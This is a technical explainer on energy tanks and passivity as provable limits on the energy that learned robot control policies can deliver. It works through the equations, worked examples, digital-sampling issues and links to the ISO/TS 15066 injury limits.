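# Energy budgets as formal limits on what a learned policy can do

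## Passivity, energy budgets and learned policies explained

An energy budget is a limit, in joules, on the work a robot's controller may do through the motors. A small program between the controller and the motors tracks this work and cuts the controller off when the budget runs out. Engineers built such programs for robot arms that touch things nobody has modelled in advance, such as tools, furniture and people. Many controllers are now trained neural networks, and their designers cannot predict from a network's weights what it will do in a new situation. Can a limit enforced from outside still bound what such a controller does?

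The same question comes up for software agents, which are programs that spend money, send messages and delete files on someone's behalf. In general, a budget is a hard limit on a running total, enforced from outside the rule that chooses the actions. A rival approach, the impact penalty, reduces an agent's reward in proportion to a measure of how much the agent changes the world. It makes sense to start with robotics because energy is conserved, which makes proofs possible.

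### Learned policies and limits on total cost

A policy is a rule that takes a description of the present situation, called the state, and returns an action. For a robot arm, the state might be the joint angles and speeds plus a camera image, and the action might be a set of motor torques. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds the rule by trial and error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the cycle that most algorithms share. The agent observes the state, applies an action, and then observes the next state and a reward, which is a number that scores the step. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to a final one. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight.

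A learned policy is the rule that training produces, and the only evidence for it is that it scored well in training. In a robot, the network's output can go to the motors directly as torques, or it can pass through a conventional controller that turns a target position into torques. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* that an energy limit, which acts on the commanded torques, works with either arrangement as long as those torques are accessible.

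Researchers who want a learned policy to respect a limit usually start from the constrained Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace it to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Each step now yields a cost $c$ as well as a reward $r$, and the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

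Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount on later steps, and $d$ is the limit. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many episodes, so a single episode can exceed the limit. For example, if $d$ is 10 and there is no discount, a policy that incurs no cost in ninety-nine episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the hundredth meets the constraint exactly. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process that must reach a target state without overheating. The constraint keeps the average cost of entering the hot zone below a threshold, but it doesn't forbid entering it.

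Some tasks need a safety limit that holds on every run, not just on average. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the example of a car that stays in its lane "on average". They call $d$ a safety budget and require every run to stay within it. Their method subtracts each step's cost from the budget, includes the remainder in the state the policy sees, and assigns an infinite penalty to any run that exceeds the budget. Training uses a large finite penalty instead, so the solution is approximate.

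The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to train on a modified reward, $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the cost $c$. The algorithm raises the weight when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit. An impact penalty has the same form, but the designer typically picks the weight. Kushwaha and colleagues warn that such a weighted sum does not guarantee that the policy stays within any limit, and that the weights need tuning.

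All of these methods work during training. Afterward, staying within the limit depends only on what the network has learned, and no separate mechanism blocks an action that would exceed it. For limits that must hold at every step, such as the maximum torque a joint can take without damage, Kushwaha and colleagues find that designers often use external mechanisms that check or alter each action before it takes effect.

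### Power ports and the passivity inequality

A hand that pushes a door with a force of 10 newtons while the door moves at half a metre per second delivers 5 watts. Force and velocity form a power port, a pair of quantities whose product is the power flowing between two systems. Torque and turning speed form a power port at a motor shaft, as do voltage and current in a circuit. Adding up the power over time gives the energy transferred.

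A robot arm has two ports that matter. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, call them the control port, where the motors act, and the interaction port, where the arm meets its surroundings. The mechanical energy $E$ of the arm then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = P_{\text{motors}} + P_{\text{contact}} - P_{\text{friction}} .$$

The first term is the power from the motors, which is torque times turning speed, summed over the joints. The second is the power from whatever touches the arm's tip, which is the contact force times the tip's velocity. The third is the power lost to friction. By conservation of energy, the arm can gain energy only from contact when the motors are off. When they are on, a controller can also add energy through the control port, and the arm can transfer that energy to a person's hand at the tip.

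Passivity is the property that rules this out. A system with state $x$, input $u$ and output $y$ is passive if it has a storage function $V$, a non-negative function of the state that plays the part of its stored energy, such that

$$V(x(t)) - V(x(0)) \;\le\; \int_0^t y(s)^{\top}u(s)\,ds$$

for every input and every later time $t$. At the interaction port the input is the contact force and the output is the velocity. In words, the store never grows by more than what came in through the port.

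If an arm starts with 2 J stored, perhaps in a spring, and a push gives it 3 J more, it then stores at most 5 J. Since the stored energy $V$ cannot drop below zero, the arm can return at most 5 J to whatever it touches, or at most 4 J if friction has taken 1 J. If it returned 6 J, the extra joule would have come from somewhere else, in practice the motors. In *Introduction to Passivity-based Control*, Borja and Ortega (2026) give the general rule that the net energy anyone can draw from a passive system is at most $V(x(0))$, the energy it held at the start.

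Unlike the safety budget in *Sauté RL*, where costs are never negative, an energy budget can refill. Power can flow either way through a port. For example, an arm that lowers a heavy load takes energy back.

The inequality also has a form that applies at each instant, $\dot V \le y^{\top}u$, when $V$ is smooth. Borja (2026), in *Passivity-Based Nonlinear Control*, notes that this form is generally much easier to handle because it does not require computing how the system will move. This is a large advantage for a learned policy, because nobody can predict its movements. The network enters the energy calculation only through the torques it commands, which a computer can multiply by the measured joint speeds regardless of how the network produced them. The storage function need not be physical energy. It can include a virtual store such as an energy tank, which is a software record of joules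 that a controller must draw on for the work its motors do.

### Why unknown surroundings call for passivity

Two theorems explain the hold that passivity has on robotics. By the first, the interconnection theorem, two passive systems joined at a port make a passive system. The reason fits in a line. At the point of contact both share one velocity $v$ and the forces on them, $F$ and $-F$, are equal and opposite, so the power that leaves one enters the other:

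$$\dot V_1 + \dot V_2 \;\le\; Fv - Fv = 0 .$$

Without energy from outside, a passive robot and a passive object can never hold more energy together than they held when they first made contact. An engineer with a passive robot therefore does not need a model of the door, the table or the rope, only the assumption that these things are passive too. Stability alone is not enough, because two systems that are each stable alone can become unstable together, as Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2021) stress in *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control*.

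The assumption that whatever the robot touches is passive is safe for furniture but not for people, because muscles inject energy. Zanella and colleagues observe that contact with an active partner still stays stable if the robot dissipates at least as much energy as the partner generates.

The second theorem is the converse of the first. For every robot that is not passive, there is a passive environment that destabilises it. For example, suppose a controller holds a 1 kg carriage at a set point on a rail. It applies a spring-like force of 100 N per metre of error and a damping force of 10 N for each metre per second. It also applies a third force that builds up at 500 N per second for each metre of error, a common way to remove small lasting errors. The textbook test for stability is that damping times stiffness must exceed mass times the third gain. For the carriage alone, 1,000 exceeds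 500, so it settles. Attaching a 1.5 kg block raises the second figure to 1,250, and the carriage swings wider and wider. The block has no motor or battery, so all the energy comes from the controller. The controller was never passive, but the carriage's behaviour on its own did not reveal this.

The converse took a while to reach its present form. Colgate and Hogan proved a version in 1988 for linear systems with one input and one output. As late as 2014, *Robot Impedance Control and Passivity Analysis* (2014) described passivity as necessary and sufficient for linear systems but merely sufficient for nonlinear ones, and real arms are nonlinear. Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *Converse passivity theorems*, closed much of that gap. They consider a system whose response stays in bounded proportion to its input and whose behaviour does not change with time. Such a system, they prove, has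 a bounded response to disturbances in contact with every passive environment if and only if it is output strictly passive, meaning that

$$\int_0^T u^{\top}y\,dt \;\ge\; \varepsilon\int_0^T \|y\|^2\,dt$$

for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, every input and every duration $T$. The robot must lose some energy whenever it moves. Bare conservation falls just short: a frictionless mass against a perfect spring is passive, yet a small push in time with its natural rhythm will build up a swing without limit.

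The converse can apply to a network with frozen weights that responds only to the current state, because such a network does not change with time. The proof of the converse does not cover a network that keeps learning during use. The one-line energy sum for the first theorem does cover a controller that changes from minute to minute, provided the inequality keeps holding.

### The dispute over "passivity as must"

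Some roboticists conclude from the two theorems that a controlled robot must be passive at the port where it meets its surroundings. Califano and colleagues report this design rule under the name "passivity as must" and trace it to a refusal to model those surroundings. Control engineers often assume that the environment has a simple form, such as being linear. Defenders of the rule consider this a mistake, because the behaviour of robot and object in contact depends on properties of the object that nobody knows beforehand. If the only assumption made about the object is that it is passive, the robot must be passive too.

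Califano and colleagues accept the logic but question the rule, which they say the wider control community does not share. They argue that passivity is unrelated to how well the robot does its job, and that a controller designed without knowing what it will touch is likely to be overcautious. Some jobs cannot be done passively at all. Their example is walking, which needs a continuous supply of energy. If a supervising program refills the energy store, the system is no longer passive. They also doubt that the distinction between passive and active surroundings is the one that matters to a designer when the task is complex.

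Nobody disputes the theorems. The disagreement is over whether a machine needs to be stable in every environment the theorems cover. The converse proves that some such environment will destabilize a non-passive machine, but it doesn't give the probability of encountering one. If the carriage above will only ever carry loads under 1 kg, it is stable without being passive, and its owner would gain nothing by making it passive.

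Practitioners also disagree about whether a robot must always stay passive. *Constraint-Aware Intent Estimation for Dynamic Human-Robot Object Co-Manipulation* (2024) describes a robot that helps a person carry an object and stiffens as it becomes more confident about where the object should go. The robot can briefly lose passivity as it stiffens, which its designers consider desirable because a confident robot ought to lead. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, instead hold that stable contact with arbitrary unknown surroundings requires passivity, but that passivity alone does not make a robot safe.

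The case for requiring passivity is somewhat stronger when the policy is learned. The owner of the carriage can skip passivity because a one-line test on three known gains and a known load shows whether the system is stable. A neural network has no such gains to read off, so even a complete list of the objects the robot will handle does not show whether it will be stable with each of them. Someone would have to test the robot with every object or enforce the energy inequality at the port, which requires no change to the network.

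## What can be proved about an energy tank around any controller

An energy tank enforces the passivity inequality by keeping a running energy balance. The designer sets a starting level, say 5 J, and a program subtracts the motors' work from it. When the tank is empty, the program replaces the controller's torques with zeros.

In *Port-Based Asymptotic Curve Tracking for Mechanical Systems*, Duindam and Stramigioli (2004) designed a controller that moves a robot's energy from unwanted directions of motion into the wanted one without adding or losing any. They listed a temporary energy store inside the controller as future work. In *Position drift compensation in port-Hamiltonian based telemanipulation*, Secchi, Stramigioli and Fantuzzi (2006) built what Califano and colleagues count as the first tank. As Secchi's team recounts in *Compensation of position errors in passivity based teleoperation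 over packet switched communication*, the tank stored part of the energy that a remote-controlled robot's controller dissipated and used it to correct the robot's position.

### The tank equations

The tank has a single variable, $z$, which exists only in the computer's memory. Its energy is

$$T(z)=\tfrac12 z^2 .$$

Like a physical energy store, the tank has a power port. The input $u$ changes the state, $\dot z=u$, and the output is $y=dT/dz=z$. The product of input and output is the rate at which the tank fills, $\dot T=yu$.

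The arm's control port carries the motor torques $\tau$ and the joint speeds $\dot q$. Suppose the controller requests torques $w$. Califano and colleagues connect the two ports through

$$\tau=\frac{w}{z}\,y,\qquad u=-\frac{w^{\top}\dot q}{z}.$$

Because $y$ equals $z$, the left-hand equation reduces to $\tau=w$, so the motors apply exactly the torques that the controller requested. Putting the right-hand equation into the fill rate gives

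$$\dot T=zu=-w^{\top}\dot q .$$

The product $w^{\top}\dot q$ is the power of the motors. The tank therefore loses exactly the energy they deliver to the arm and regains exactly the energy they take back, for instance when they slow the arm down. Engineers call such a link power-preserving because it neither creates nor loses energy.

The arm's own energy $E$ changes at the rate $P_{\text{motors}}+P_{\text{contact}}-P_{\text{friction}}$, as before. Adding the tank's energy cancels the motor term:

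$$\frac{d}{dt}(E+T)=P_{\text{contact}}-P_{\text{friction}}\;\le\;P_{\text{contact}} .$$

This is the passivity inequality at the interaction port, with $E+T$ as the storage function. If the minimum of $E$ is set to zero, whatever touches the arm can draw at most $E(0)+T(0)$ from it, however long the contact lasts. An arm that starts at rest in its lowest position with 5 J in the tank can transfer at most 5 J. An arm that starts raised can transfer more, because the tank does not include gravitational potential energy, which is about 25 J for 5 kg raised half a metre.

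This derivation doesn't depend on how the controller picks $w$, so it holds for a neural network or a random number generator. To ensure passivity, older designs had to make the controller imitate a passive physical object, such as a spring with a damper. Califano and colleagues consider avoiding this requirement an important advantage of the tank.

The bound holds even for a controller built to do harm, provided the controller has no other route to the motors and cannot write to the memory that holds $z$. Both conditions are assumptions behind the equations, and the designer has to ensure separately that the software meets them.

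Someone who knows the controller's equations can make the tank less restrictive. *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects* (Brunner, Giacomini and colleagues, 2022) describes a tank for a drone that pushes a cart of unknown mass. The tank covers only the three controller terms that can add energy. The other terms only remove energy, and the tank recovers some of what they remove. If damping removes power $d$ and a share $\eta\le 1$ of it goes into the tank, the total energy changes at the rate $P_{\text{contact}}-(1-\eta)d$, which is still no more than $P_{\text{contact}}$. A neural network's output is not separated into terms like these, so a tank around one has to cover all the work the motors do.

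### The cutoff and the mass example

The link divides by $z$, so it breaks down when the tank is empty. The program therefore watches the level and passes on altered torques $\bar w$:

$$\bar w=\begin{cases} w & \text{if } T\ge\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } T<\varepsilon,\end{cases}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small reserve. Once the command is zero the motors add nothing, and the unpowered arm is passive. This is the version that Zanella and colleagues use. Califano and colleagues keep the controller connected below the reserve while energy is flowing back into the tank. Their version lets an arm with an empty tank still use its motors to brake, whereas the stricter one leaves it to coast. The controller can also regain its connection if a supervising program refills the tank, and the total bound then grows by whatever the supervisor adds.

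Their worked example has a 1 kg mass, initially at rest, and a controller that pushes it with a constant force of 1 N. The tank starts with 1 J. After $t$ seconds the mass moves at $t$ metres per second, so the push delivers $t$ watts, and the tank holds

$$T(t)=1-\tfrac12 t^2$$

joules. It is empty after $\sqrt2$ seconds, or about 1.41 s. By then the mass has travelled 1 m and moves at 1.41 m/s, which gives it a kinetic energy of exactly 1 J. The joule has moved from the tank to the mass. Without friction the mass carries on at that speed, because the cutoff removes the force and leaves the motion.

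A push of 10 N would empty the tank after 0.14 s and 10 cm, and the mass would again be moving at 1.41 m/s. The controller can vary how quickly it uses the joule, which matters for safety, but it cannot use more than one joule.

In a 2018 paper, Min Zheng, Tangqing Yuan and Tao Huang proposed the energy function $T(z)=e^{z}$, which seems to avoid the division by zero. Its slope is also $e^{z}$, which is positive for every finite $z$, so the link seems to work at any level without the cutoff.

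Califano and colleagues show with the same mass why this fails. The energy that leaves the tank depends on the force and the speed, and neither has anything to do with the formula for $T$. The level is still $1-\tfrac12t^2$, and the state that goes with it is

$$z(t)=\ln\!\big(1-\tfrac12t^2\big).$$

At 1 s the state is about −0.7, at 1.4 s it is −3.9, and as the time approaches 1.41 s it falls without limit. After that the tank equation has no solution. The exponential only relabels the levels, so an empty tank is labelled minus infinity instead of zero. It also means that $E+T$ no longer has a minimum at the resting state, which the usual proof of stability requires. The check on the level is still needed, whichever function the designer picks.

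### Task energy

Any finite initial tank level makes the robot passive, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing one. The choice depends on the task. Task energy is the smallest initial level with which a given controller can finish a given task. Zanella and colleagues credit the term to a 2015 paper by Christopher Schindlbeck and Sami Haddadin.

If the tank starts above the task energy, the cutoff never triggers. The motors apply the requested torques unchanged, so the robot moves exactly as it would without the tank. This partly answers the complaint that passivity reduces performance, because a sufficiently full tank has no effect on performance in any task that takes a finite amount of energy. But a very full tank also restrains the robot very little, so a robot with a million joules available is passive in the formal sense but not in practice.

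Task energy depends on the tank's rules as well as the task. Suppose a controller speeds up a 1 kg mass to 1 m/s and then brakes it to a stop, ten times. Each start takes 0.5 J, and each stop returns it. If the returned energy goes back into the tank, 0.5 J is enough for the whole task; otherwise the tank needs 5 J. Zanella and colleagues choose not to return energy to the tank because many machines cannot recover it from braking. The tank's level can then only fall, and the task energy is the total energy the motors spent.

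Nobody can calculate this figure from a network's weights, so Zanella and colleagues measure it. They run the policy many times without the cutoff, record the most energy used in any run, and start the tank with slightly more. The energy ceiling is proved, but these runs give only a statistical estimate of whether the policy will finish the task within it. If the next run takes place under the same conditions as 100 measured ones, each of the 101 is equally likely to use the most energy, so the next run has at most about a 1% chance of exceeding the previous maximum. If the conditions change, the estimate no longer applies, but an empty tank is then a useful warning that the task is not going as it did in the trials.

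An energy tank can also enforce the ceiling without a sudden cut to zero. Zanella and colleagues compare their work with that of Federico Benzi, Beatrice Capelli and others, in which the program looks for the torques closest to the requested ones that will not empty the tank. The motion then departs from the requested one before the tank is empty, by an amount that depends on the starting level. Those designs take the starting level as given, whereas Zanella and colleagues estimate the task energy and do not interfere with the policy until the estimate proves too low.

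### The theorem for digital controllers

The equations so far assume that the tank's energy level is updated continuously as the motors do work. A real program reads its sensors at intervals and holds each command until the next reading. If it multiplied the torque by the joint speed at the start of each interval and by the interval's length, it would only estimate the energy, because the speed changes during the interval.

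Zanella and colleagues avoid the estimate by multiplying the torque by the angle through which the joint turns. When the torque is constant over an interval, this gives the exact work done, however the speed varies. Suppose a motor applies 2 N·m for 20 milliseconds while its joint speeds up steadily from 1 to 2 radians per second. The joint turns 0.03 radians, so the motor delivers 0.06 J. A calculation from the starting speed would have given 0.04 J.

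Let $w_k$ be the torques during interval $k$, $q_k$ the joint angles at its start, and $T_k$ the tank level at that moment. Their update rule without refilling is

$$T_{k+1}=T_k-\max\big\{0,\;w_k^{\top}(q_{k+1}-q_k)\big\}.$$

The theorem states that, with this rule, the total energy $E_k+T_k$ never rises over an interval by more than the energy that came in through contact:

$$(E_{k+1}+T_{k+1})-(E_k+T_k)\;\le\;\text{contact energy during interval }k .$$

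The proof uses the arm's energy balance. Over the interval, the arm's energy changes by the motor work plus the contact energy minus the friction loss. If the motor work is positive, the tank falls by the same amount, so the total changes by the contact energy minus the friction loss. If the motor work is negative, the tank doesn't change, and the total rises by less than the contact energy. Friction losses are never negative, so the inequality holds in both cases. It holds for intervals of any length, and the policy appears in the proof only through the torques $w_k$.

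For this result to hold on a physical robot, the torque must stay constant within each interval. A policy often outputs a target speed 50 times a second and leaves a faster inner controller to compute the torques. The tank must then be updated every time the torque changes. The position sensor must also be at the motor. If a springy gearbox lies between them, the motor can do work by winding up the gearbox while the sensor registers no movement.

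The torque used to calculate the tank's energy level must also match the torque that the motor applies. Duindam and Stramigioli note that most passivity-based proofs assume perfect velocity sensors and force actuators. A motor that delivers 5% more torque than the program commands will put 5.25 J into the arm from a 5 J tank. A designer can measure such errors and allow for them by starting the tank at a lower level.

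### Overdrawing the tank by one interval

There is a small gap between the sampled theorem and the cutoff, because the program checks the tank's level before each interval but can calculate the energy used only after the joint has moved. If the level is just above the reserve and the motors then do more work than the tank holds, the level falls below zero. This is an inference from the order of the two operations, which Zanella and colleagues do not discuss.

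In the mass example, with 50 checks per second and no reserve, the tank still holds 0.02 J at the 1.40 s check, so the program lets the push continue. At 1.42 s the level is −0.008 J, a shortfall of less than 1% of the budget. With 1,000 checks per second, the shortfall would be about 0.001 J.

The motors can overdraw the tank by at most the energy they deliver in one interval between checks, because the next check cuts them off. A motor that applies 50 N·m at 2 radians per second delivers 2 J in 20 milliseconds, which is a large error for a 5 J tank. With a thousand checks per second, it delivers only 0.1 J between checks. A designer can prevent the overdraft by making the reserve $\varepsilon$ at least as large as the most energy the motors can deliver in one interval. Otherwise the actual budget is the starting level plus that maximum. The robot is still passive with this larger budget,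 since adding a constant to the storage function doesn't affect how it changes.

Another approach is to predict how much energy an action will use before allowing it. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025) does this with a passivity filter, a layer between policy and motors that alters commands that would break the energy rules. The policy sets how far the robot's hand should move and the stiffness of the virtual spring that pulls it there. The filter calculates the power the spring is about to draw and includes it in the level it checks against the tank's limits. It also scales the torques down when energy would leave the tank faster than a set limit. The calculation uses the hand's velocity at the start of the step, so it can be slightly wrong, but it should catch most commands that would overdraw the tank.

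The filter also behaves differently when the tank runs out. It stops the policy from stiffening the spring any further but otherwise lets the controller continue, so the robot doesn't go limp. A spring of constant stiffness is passive if its far end stays still, but here the policy keeps moving that end by choosing new displacements of up to 3 cm along each of two axes. Stretching a spring of 1,000 N per metre by 3 cm stores 0.45 J. On a plain reading of the published equations, nothing subtracts this energy from the tank once it is empty. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this, but their guarantee seems to require that the far end stay fixed after depletion or that the energy used to move it be deducted from the tank. The cruder rule of setting all torques to zero avoids this problem.

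Because of the prediction, the filter also works with only one kind of controller. The network can be a black box, but the filter has to be designed for the spring and damper that turn the network's output into torques. The meter of Zanella and colleagues needs only the torque and displacement at each motor, so they could put it around a door-opening policy that others had trained and published, without retraining the policy.

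### Limits that need the robot's energy function

The proofs above use the robot's energy $E$, but the tank's program never has to calculate it, because the physical arm obeys conservation of energy whether or not anyone knows its mass. The tank therefore works for an arm that nobody has modelled.

A tank that only meters the motors cannot guarantee a limit on the arm's kinetic energy. The meter records how much energy the motors have added, but the arm may also have gained energy from being pushed or from falling. To keep the arm's kinetic energy below 2 J at all times, a designer needs a formula for that energy, and so needs to know the arm's masses and how they are distributed.

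The usual tool for such a limit is a control barrier function, a function of the state that is positive or zero in the allowed states and negative elsewhere, such as 2 J minus the kinetic energy. At every moment, a filter changes the policy's command only as much as needed to keep the function from falling below zero. If the energy formula is wrong, the filter enforces the wrong limit.

Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, work out what remains of the guarantee when engineers learn the energy function from measurements. They assume the connections between the parts, the friction and the effect of the motors are known, so only the energy function has to be learned. They estimate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a best guess and a margin of error for every state.

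Their filter allows for error in two places. One margin surrounds the stored energy, and the true values lie within it with probability at least $1-\eta_{\text{ptB}}$. The other surrounds the predicted motion of the system when no command acts on it, and holds with probability at least $1-\eta_{\text{dr}}$. The filter always assumes the worst case inside both margins. If the system starts in the region that the filter treats as safe, then

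$$\Pr\big(\text{it stays within its true limits forever}\mid\text{data}\big)\;\ge\;1-(\eta_{\text{dr}}+\eta_{\text{ptB}}).$$

When both margins contain the true values, the filter's pessimistic limits lie inside the real ones, so by the standard barrier theorem the system stays within the real limits. The guarantee can fail only if at least one margin is wrong, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the two separate chances. Setting each $\eta$ to 0.05 gives a probability of at least 90% that the guarantee holds. Setting each to 0.5, as Leung and Paré do in one of their simulations for comparison, lowers that bound to zero.

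The conditions are more demanding than those for a tank. The margins have to hold at every state at once, including states far from any measurement. The filter must always be able to find a command that satisfies its constraint, and the true energy function must be among those possible under the statistical model. Leung and Paré tested the bound on a simulated mass on a spring, with 20 noisy observations in each trial and a controller that would break the limits without the filter. Violations became more frequent with larger values of $\eta$, and the margin on energy mattered more than the margin on motion. More training data made violations rarer.

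The 90% in the example is a probability over the energy functions that fit the data, not the share of runs that are safe. The robot has only one true energy function, and if that function falls in the remaining 10%, the robot may break its limit every time it starts from the same position. Collecting more data reduces this risk, but repeating a successful run from the same position helps little. A tank doesn't have this weakness because its program contains no energy function that could be wrong.

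## What the proof does not promise about safety

The passivity theorem limits the total energy a robot can pass on. Whether that energy hurts anyone depends on how fast it arrives, where it lands and what it sets off, and the inequality includes none of these. Califano and colleagues point out that safety, unlike passivity, has no general mathematical definition, because it depends on the task, the machine and the hazard. Engineers have therefore added further limits to the basic energy tank.

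### Large tanks and fast releases

A 10 J tank delivers an average of 1,000 W if it empties in 0.01 seconds and 1 W if it empties over 10 seconds. The robot is passive in both cases. In their 2026 review of safety constraints, Zanella and colleagues write that a tank with a generous starting level becomes little more than "a trick to formally prove passivity".

A tank that starts with little energy can end up holding a lot, because many designs refill it with part of the energy that the controller's damping removes. If a person pushes the arm back and forth against that damping for a minute, the tank can fill with energy from the person's work, and the controller can later release all of it at once. Passivity permits this because the robot returns no more energy than it received. The usual remedy is to cap the tank's level, which Califano and colleagues describe as a virtual overflow valve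 that discards any energy arriving once the tank is full. Discarding energy only lowers the total, so passivity still holds. The cap limits how much the controller can release in one burst, but with refills the controller can still use far more over an hour.

A flow limit deals with the speed of release. Suppose the controller's command would draw power $P$ from the tank and the designer allows at most $P_{\max}$. The program multiplies the command by

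$$\alpha=\begin{cases}P_{\max}/P & \text{if } P>P_{\max},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Power is force times velocity, so at a given velocity, scaling the force by $\alpha$ reduces the power to exactly $P_{\max}$. With a 0.6 W cap, 10 J takes at least 16.7 seconds to leave the tank.

*Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) applies a flow limit and an energy limit to a learned policy through a single factor. The factor is at most $P_{\max}/p$ and at most $T/(p\,\Delta t)$, where $p$ is the absolute value of the power, $T$ is the tank level and $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step. The second ratio stops a step from drawing more energy than the tank holds, apart from small errors when the speed changes during the step. Because $p$ is never negative, braking drains the tank as much as pushing does, and the tank never refills.

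A valve-based energy tank has an adjustable outlet. Shahriari, Johannsmeier and Haddadin introduced the idea in *Valve-based Virtual Energy Tanks* (2018) for controllers with several parts that can each add energy, and set the valves by the priority of each part's task. The drone controller of Brunner and colleagues has a separate valve for each of its three energy-adding terms, so it can throttle one and leave the others at full strength. When the tank is wrapped around a neural network, a single valve has to scale the network's whole command.

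Loss of contact is a common test of these designs. A robot that presses on a surface hardly moves, so it delivers almost no power however hard it pushes. If the surface gives way, the arm speeds up under the same force and the power rises sharply. In *A Novel Safety-Aware Energy Tank Formulation Based on Control Barrier Functions*, Michel, Saveriano and Lee (2024) had a KUKA robot arm press down with 10 N and then lose contact. The tank held 10 J with a floor of 9.5 J, so it could release at most 0.5 J, at no more than 0.6 W. The arm slowed down and stopped with the tank, whereas without it the arm accelerated until it hit the table.

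A flow-limited tank does not always prevent a hard impact. In *Design of an Energy-Aware Cartesian Impedance Controller for Collaborative Disassembly* (2023), Hjorth, Lamon and colleagues fitted a cordless drill to a robot arm and had it undo a screw that was 10 mm shorter than the robot's planner expected, as if the shaft had broken. The drill slipped off and struck the workbench. Later a person pulled the arm aside and let go, and it struck the bench again.

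| Controller | Impact after the slip | Impact after the release |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual spring and damper, no tank | 15 N | 18 N |
| Force controller, tank with flow limit | 26 N | 34 N |
| Virtual spring and damper, tank with flow limit, and caps on the arm's total energy and power | 1.2 N | 2.6 N |

The spring-and-damper controller is passive without a tank, yet it hit the bench about twelve times harder than the third controller. The force controller did worst even though it had a tank with a flow limit, because it kept trying to apply the requested force after the screw had gone. The third controller capped the combined energy of the arm and its virtual spring at 0.7 J, which requires a model of the arm's masses. This was a proof of concept, and the controllers differed in more than their limits, so the figures do not isolate the effect of any one limit. Hjorth and colleagues also had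 to choose the tank's size and flow limit by hand.

### Whether passivity requires a flow limit

Zhang and colleagues state that making a robot passive requires limits on both the tank's energy and the flow. Califano and colleagues treat a fast release as a safety problem in a robot that is already passive. The definition of passivity supports Califano and colleagues, because it compares the energy stored with the energy supplied and contains no term for the rate. In the example of the 1 kg mass, pushes of 10 N and 1 N both end with 1 J of kinetic energy, and the proof covers both. Shahriari and colleagues also present power limits as a use of tanks "beyond ensuring passivity".

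Hjorth and colleagues argue that a sudden rise in energy can cause unstable behaviour even when the tank is bounded. That is a good practical reason for a flow limit, but a sudden rise does not violate the passivity inequality if the tank supplies the energy.

In real controllers the two questions do overlap. A flow limit shrinks the overdraft that can build up between checks of the tank: at 0.5 W and 1,000 checks per second, it is at most 0.0005 J. The tank of Michel and colleagues goes further, because its passivity proof actually uses the flow limit. Their recorded outflow follows the real one with a slight delay, so the record can briefly overstate what is left. The proof requires

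$$k_f>\frac{P_{\max}}{\varepsilon},$$

where $k_f$ is the rate at which the record catches up and $\varepsilon$ is the tank's floor. In their contact-loss test, this means a $k_f$ above 0.063 per second, and they used 100. For an ideal tank, though, the flow limit is a safety measure that passivity does not need.

### Joules, injury and ISO/TS 15066

A robot that holds a hand against a wall without moving delivers no power, however hard it presses, so the squeeze neither changes the tank level nor triggers the flow limit. Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, note that a trapped person may be unable to get free even after the robot has stopped. Their controller therefore also limits the energy in its virtual springs, which keep pressing when nothing moves.

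The same energy can also affect the body very differently. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle, which presses with more than 1,000 N per square centimetre, to a foam ball, which stays under 50. With equal energy, the needle causes sharp pain and the ball causes little or none. Researchers have measured the energy that breaks a skull or damages a neck, but most of the data come from cadavers, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, and are of little use for predicting bruises.

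The official limits therefore start from force and pressure. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work next to people, which sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. One of its main sources is a University of Mainz study that measured how much pressure causes pain at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification generally allows twice the force, except on the skull, forehead and face.

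These limits are still current. Zanella and colleagues report that they appear unchanged in Annex M of the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, a full standard. Under the revision, robots also no longer count as collaborative in themselves, and designers have to validate the particular application.

The specification converts force into energy by treating the body part as a spring. A force $f$ on tissue of stiffness $k$ stores $f^2/2k$. If a robot with effective mass $m_R$ hits a body part of mass $m_H$ at speed $v$, the two move together at the moment of greatest compression, and by then the tissue has absorbed

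$$\tfrac12\mu v^2,\qquad \mu=\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}.$$

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed, $v_{\max}=f_{\max}/\sqrt{\mu k}$.

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, use a tank to limit kinetic energy directly, without the conversion to speed. The arm starts at rest, draws all its kinetic energy from the tank and returns it when braking, so its kinetic energy can never exceed the tank's starting level minus its floor. In their simulation, the tank started at 5 J with a floor of 3.4 J, which allowed 1.6 J of kinetic energy while a person's chest was the nearest body part. When the shoulders became nearest, the program lowered the floor to 2.5 J, which raised the limit to 2.5 J.

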